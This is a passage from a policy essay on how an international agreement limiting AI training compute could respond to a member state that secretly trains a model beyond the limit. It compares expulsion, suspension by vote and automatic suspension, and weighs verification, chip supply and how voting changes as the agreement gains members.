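The notice period affects only a state that leaves openly, because a secret defector gives no notice. A state that obeyed the rules until its membership ended and then began the same run would have its model 481 days after giving notice under a 12-month rule, or about 236 days after under a four-month rule.

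Finke recommends a four-month notice period so that members can leave quickly if a state outside the agreement is about to catch up with them. But a short notice period also helps a member that wants to race. Members could instead keep the longer period and agree to raise the limit together if an outsider came close.

Even a response that arrives 26 days before the run would end stops it only if the defector is using computing power that others control. If the defector owns the chips and keeps them on its own territory, training continues to day 116. Unless the other members had already built in a way to disable the chips, they would have to consider sabotage or force.

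### What members cannot take back

The other members can suspend a member's vote and later restore it, because the vote has value only if they count it, but they cannot reliably take away a trained model. The model is a file of numbers that its owner can copy onto any number of drives, and no inspector can confirm that every copy has been deleted. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Scher and colleagues warn that once someone has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe, limits on training are no longer enough and governments must also control its use.

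Delivered chips are a less extreme case. Exporters can refuse to repair or replace them, and the chips eventually become outdated, but they keep working in the meantime.

An agreement can even make the defector's gain last longer. In an open race, a developer with a nine-month lead may lose it nine months later. If one member of an agreement cheats and the others keep obeying the limit, they never catch up. They have to either accept the defector's lead or stop obeying the limit themselves.

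Waiting for public proof of a violation would delay suspension further. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of a model's training and its announcement, and a government could keep its model secret for much longer.

Suspension could still reduce what the defector gains from the model. Without new chips or foreign cloud computing, the defector would struggle to serve millions of users or train a successor. That would hurt a state seeking commercial advantage but do little against one that wanted the model for a single large cyberattack.

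### A reason to stay

Inspectors should be able to check the conditions for reinstatement. The agreement could require the defector to declare and surrender the hidden chips, hand over its training records and open the site to inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons set similar conditions for Syria. Requiring the defector to delete the model would also be reasonable, but nobody could verify that it had done so.

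A state that has finished its training run could accept all of this with little loss, get its supplies back and keep a copy of the model. Other members would see that it had gained by cheating, as North Korea did in 1994. Returning the benefits in stages, as Maurice proposed for Hungary, would reduce this problem. Members could restore supervised cloud computing first and chip sales only after a year or more of clean inspections. The defector would also come back with fewer chips than before. It would still have gained something, and the others may have to accept that to get their inspectors back in.

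The prospect of looser limits may be a better reason to stay. Finke proposes that an agreement last five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the limit. A member that expects to be allowed to train larger models has less reason to do so in secret. A ban that could last for decades offers no such prospect. But Finke admits that developers confident of an early end would spend the time preparing to race.

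### Three designs, one defection

Suppose the hidden run is discovered on day 60 under each of three agreements. In the first, members vote to expel the defector. In the second, they vote to suspend its benefits but leave its duties in place. In the third, a finding by the inspectors suspends its benefits within five days unless members vote to block the suspension. The third agreement also requires any state that leaves to give 12 months' notice, and chip suppliers' contracts give inspectors access after the state has left.

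| | Immediate expulsion | Suspension by vote | Automatic suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies stop | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 75 |
| Training on rented foreign chips | Stops on day 90 | Stops on day 90 | Stops on day 75 |
| Training on the defector's own chips | Ends on day 116 | Ends on day 116 | Ends on day 116 |
| Duty to obey the limits | Ends on day 80 | Lasts until the state leaves | Lasts at least 12 months after notice |
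| Duty to admit inspectors | Ends on day 80 | Lasts until the state leaves | Continues after exit wherever the state uses chips sold under the contracts |
| Main weakness | Frees the defector to train more models | Needs a vote | A mistaken finding punishes an innocent state |

None of the three measures stops a training run on the defector's own chips, so they differ mainly in how they affect its next model. Expulsion is the worst of them, because an expelled state may train as much as it likes without breaking any rule. It makes sense only if the defector has already shut out the inspectors and is using its seat to obstruct the other members.

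Automatic suspension seems best in theory, and it would close off rented computing 15 days sooner. But the UN's rule on unpaid dues was also automatic, and in 1965 the members declined to apply it to the Soviet Union and France. An AI agreement would likewise depend on governments ordering their companies to stop deliveries. States may also refuse to join if a technical report is enough to cut off their chip supply. A quick appeal would help, as long as supplies stayed cut off while members heard it.

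### From a few chip producers to many members

An agreement might start with the few states that make advanced chips or the machines for making them. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) calls on democracies to use a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. A group of that kind would have a great deal of chips and equipment to withhold, and could cut off supplies once a handful of governments agreed. But a club of democracies would not bind China. If China did join, it would surely object to Taiwan signing as a state, so Taiwan, home of the most important chipmaker, might have to take part under some other arrangement.

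Most later members would buy chips, not make them. Growth would then bring in new voters without adding much that the club could withhold.

Suppose the club has ten members and suspending one requires the votes of two-thirds of the others. If two of the other nine side with the defector, seven vote for suspension and it passes. The club then grows to 30, and ten of the 20 newcomers also side with the defector. Now 17 members vote for suspension, three fewer than the 20 required, so it fails. Under the automatic design, suspension stands unless a majority of the other 29 members votes to cancel it, so the defector's 12 supporters would need three more votes. An innocent state would need 15 supporters, which would be difficult but possible to find. Growth would hinder expulsion most if expulsion required unanimity.

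Adding members does help with the problem of the accused state's own vote. A council of only the United States and China, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, must either let the accused state block the ruling or leave the decision to its rival. Only a council with several other members can exclude the accused state from the vote and still give it a fair hearing.

A dominant member could also misuse the rules. The United States kept South Africa out of the G20 in 2026 without showing that South Africa had broken any rule, and it already decides alone who may buy American chips. It could accuse a commercial rival of a breach and stop deliveries while the other members debated. Automatic suspension would be the easiest to misuse this way if intelligence from one government were enough to trigger it. Penalties should begin only after inspectors confirm the breach at the site or the accused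 country refuses them entry. The draft contains one modest protection against harassment, a limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country.

Late joiners have a further reason for caution, because they would accept the same limits as the founders without the large data centres and powerful models that the founders already had. A suspended newcomer would also lose nearly all its advanced computing, while a suspended founder would lose very little. Potential newcomers may see the agreement as a way of keeping them behind, and some will stay out.

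The founders could answer this by putting something of their own at risk. Scher and colleagues mention the option of placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. The same arrangement could apply to a founder that broke the limits, and it is one of the few ways others could impose a loss on a leading power. A leading power would be reluctant to agree, partly because it might want to cheat and partly because data centres abroad can be attacked. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*.
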